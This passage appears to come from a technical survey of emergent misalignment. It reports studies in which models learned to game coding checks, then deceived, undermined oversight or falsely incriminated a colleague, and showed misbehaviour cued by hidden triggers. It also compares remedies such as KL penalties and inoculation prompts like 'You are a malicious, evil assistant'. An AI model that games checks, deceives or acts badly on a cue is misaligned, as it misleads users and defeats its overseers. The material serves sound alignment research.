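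Outside researchers don't have Claude's weights or the details of its training, so they can't check that result directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, therefore tried to reproduce it with public models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on coding tasks whose checks had known weaknesses. In one version, the prompt described the weaknesses and told the model not to exploit them. In another, the model first learned about them from about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts.

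In the first version, all four models learned to game the checks under most settings. In the second, only the Olmo models did. For some of the models that learned to do this, the table shows how often they misbehaved on average across six unrelated tests, and how often on the test that contributed most to that average, in which the model could falsely incriminate a colleague.

| Model | How it learned of the weaknesses | Average of six tests | Incriminating a colleague |
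|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

Golechha and colleagues call the wider misalignment inconsistent. In the first Olmo 7B run, a single test accounts for about five-sixths of the average. The researchers also trained comparison models on the same tasks with the weaknesses removed. Compared with these, the larger Olmo model had clearly become worse after learning from the documents, but the result for the smaller one was less certain because its comparison model had also become slightly worse. For two of the four models, the documents raised the average before any reinforcement learning, so gaming the checks may not have caused the whole increase.

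The models themselves may partly explain the weak effect. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Olmo model on insecure code, its average rose by only about four points. That is much less than the GPT-4o results would suggest, although the tests were different.

OpenAI's results also suggest that a bad habit can spread to only certain kinds of misbehavior. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real coding problems gave no misaligned answers on their main test, but became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. A developer who asked the model only the usual general questions would have missed these changes.

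### Three remedies and what they cost

Developers can try to keep the bad habit from spreading during fine-tuning in three main ways. They can mix good examples from other subjects into the training data, which keeps some of the earlier tasks in the objective, much as continued text prediction did for InstructGPT. They can penalize the model for changing its answers. Or they can ask for the bad behavior in the training prompts.

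The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure of difference that distillation lowers between a student and its teacher. This time it compares the model with its original version, and training lowers

loss = task loss + λ × average of [Σ p(v) log( p(v) / p₀(v) )]

Here p(v) and p₀(v) are the probabilities that the model and its original version assign to token v. The average is over positions in the text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

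The third remedy is inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example, then removed it when they tested the model. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters. When the training prompts included a statement that the model always spoke Spanish, it later answered in English, often still in capitals.

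They suggest that the method works because the instruction makes the unwanted behavior more likely before training, so training changes the model's general behavior less. Suppose a model has a 1% probability of giving a bad answer. The training loss on that answer is −log 0.01 = 4.6, and the size of the gradient on its log-odds is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 80%, the loss is 0.22 and the gradient is 0.20, about a fifth as large. The same reasoning explains why requests for a security class reduced misalignment, since they also make insecure code likely before training.

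Kaczér and colleagues compared the remedies on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, and the table averages the four results. The altered arithmetic gave the usual symbols new meanings.

| Remedy | Misaligned on unrelated questions | Misaligned on the trained subject | Incoherent on unrelated questions | Correct on altered arithmetic |
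|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 5% random good examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 28.5% |
| 5% selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 36.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 34.6% |

A high figure in the second column is good, because the researchers wanted the model to learn the task without misbehaving elsewhere. This matters, for example, to a company that wants flawed code for testing its security tools.

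The KL penalty takes little computation, but it limits every change to the model, good or bad. It roughly halved what the model learned about the trained subject and prevented it from learning the altered arithmetic at all. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalised model did slightly better than the ordinary one. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the fine-tuning examples themselves. Applying it to prompts on other subjects would interfere less with the new task, but developers would have to choose those subjects.

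Mixing in good examples preserved what the model learned, at a cost of 5% more training. Randomly chosen examples left many answers incoherent. The better version selected examples that an aligned model predicts well and misaligned models predict badly, using the score

score = (misaligned models' loss − aligned model's loss) / aligned model's loss

apart from a small constant that keeps the division stable. An example with losses of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.6. To use this method, a developer first has to create some misaligned models and run them on all the candidate examples. The mixture can also become expensive. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that making good examples a third of the data means adding 50% more examples, while inoculation adds none.

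Inoculation did worst in this comparison, although Tan and colleagues found that it almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4.1 on three datasets. Kaczér and colleagues also found it more effective in a model with 32 billion weights, though it interfered more with the trained behavior there. One likely reason for the variation is that some instructions bring out more of the bad behavior before training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, found that these instructions tend to protect better. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to bring out the behavior, perhaps because the models refused to obey them.

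Inoculation prompting also requires developers to know in advance which behavior they want to prevent. Wichers and colleagues report that it sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened its effect. In reinforcement learning, it substantially reduced misalignment in Anthropic's training, according to Dubiński and colleagues, but when Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on the smaller Olmo model, the highest misalignment rates on two of the tests occurred with inoculation prompts.

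### Misbehavior that returns with a cue

All these comparisons count misaligned answers to ordinary questions, which can make a remedy look better than it is. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and good conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. But when the researchers asked the same questions and told the models to write their answers as Python strings, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in the training data.

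The good conversations looked nothing like the coding tasks, so a model could fit both kinds of example by behaving badly only when a prompt looked like code. Resemblance to code then works like a shortcut feature, and the good examples may even help the model learn it. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when the good and bad examples closely resembled each other. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisoned fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions safely, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

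The effect was smaller when good training followed the bad training. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when given the Python instruction. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would probably have missed this.

After inoculation, the added instruction or something that resembles it can cue misbehavior. GPT-4.1 models that had learned insecure code under the "evil assistant" instruction also misbehaved when told to be truth-seeking or honest, but the original model and one trained on secure code did not. This could matter in practice because companies that deploy assistants usually add their own instructions.

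In Anthropic's training, unlike in these experiments, the model probably learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences with GPT-4.1 and other models, using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 learned from another model's wrong answers, repeating the inoculation instruction later made 21.6% of its answers misaligned. When it learned from its own wrong answers, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning also helped but didn't eliminate the problem. Learning from its own answers didn't substantially help a smaller Qwen model, so the remedy may not carry over to other models.
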